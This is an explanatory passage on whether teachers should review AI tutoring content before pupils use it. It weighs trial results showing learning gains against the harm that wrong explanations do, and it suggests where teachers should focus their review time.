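There are good reasons to skip the teacher's review. Teachers are short of time, they miss errors too, and a pupil who waits a day for an approved answer may lose interest. Help that is occasionally wrong can also be better than no help. In the British trial, pupils did 10 points better on the next topic after AI tutoring than after a pre-written hint. If a wrong explanation sets a pupil back 35 points, as in the statistics study, the tutoring would still do better on average than the hint unless it was wrong on more than about 29 percent of topics (10 / 35). This estimate is rough because the two studies measured different things in different people, and human tutors supervised the AI in the British trial, but it leaves a wide margin for error.

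The main objection to the argument from averages is that an average hides the harm to learners who encounter an error. The harm is greatest for beginners, who are the least likely to notice the mistake. If the teacher hasn't read the material either, the mistake may surface only in an exam. The argument also compares AI help with a hint, but a school with a decent textbook could often offer the textbook instead. And where a checker catches only a quarter or a half of the errors, an AI check is a weak reason to skip the teacher's review.

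Teachers should probably spend their reviewing time on texts that many pupils will read. Ten minutes spent checking a quiz's answer key protects every pupil who takes the quiz, compared with one pupil for a chatbot conversation. Teachers should also read first explanations of a topic and anything that counts towards a mark, even when the checker has found no errors. Extra practice for pupils who already know the basics is better suited to release without review. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, similarly suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students are preparing for the test.
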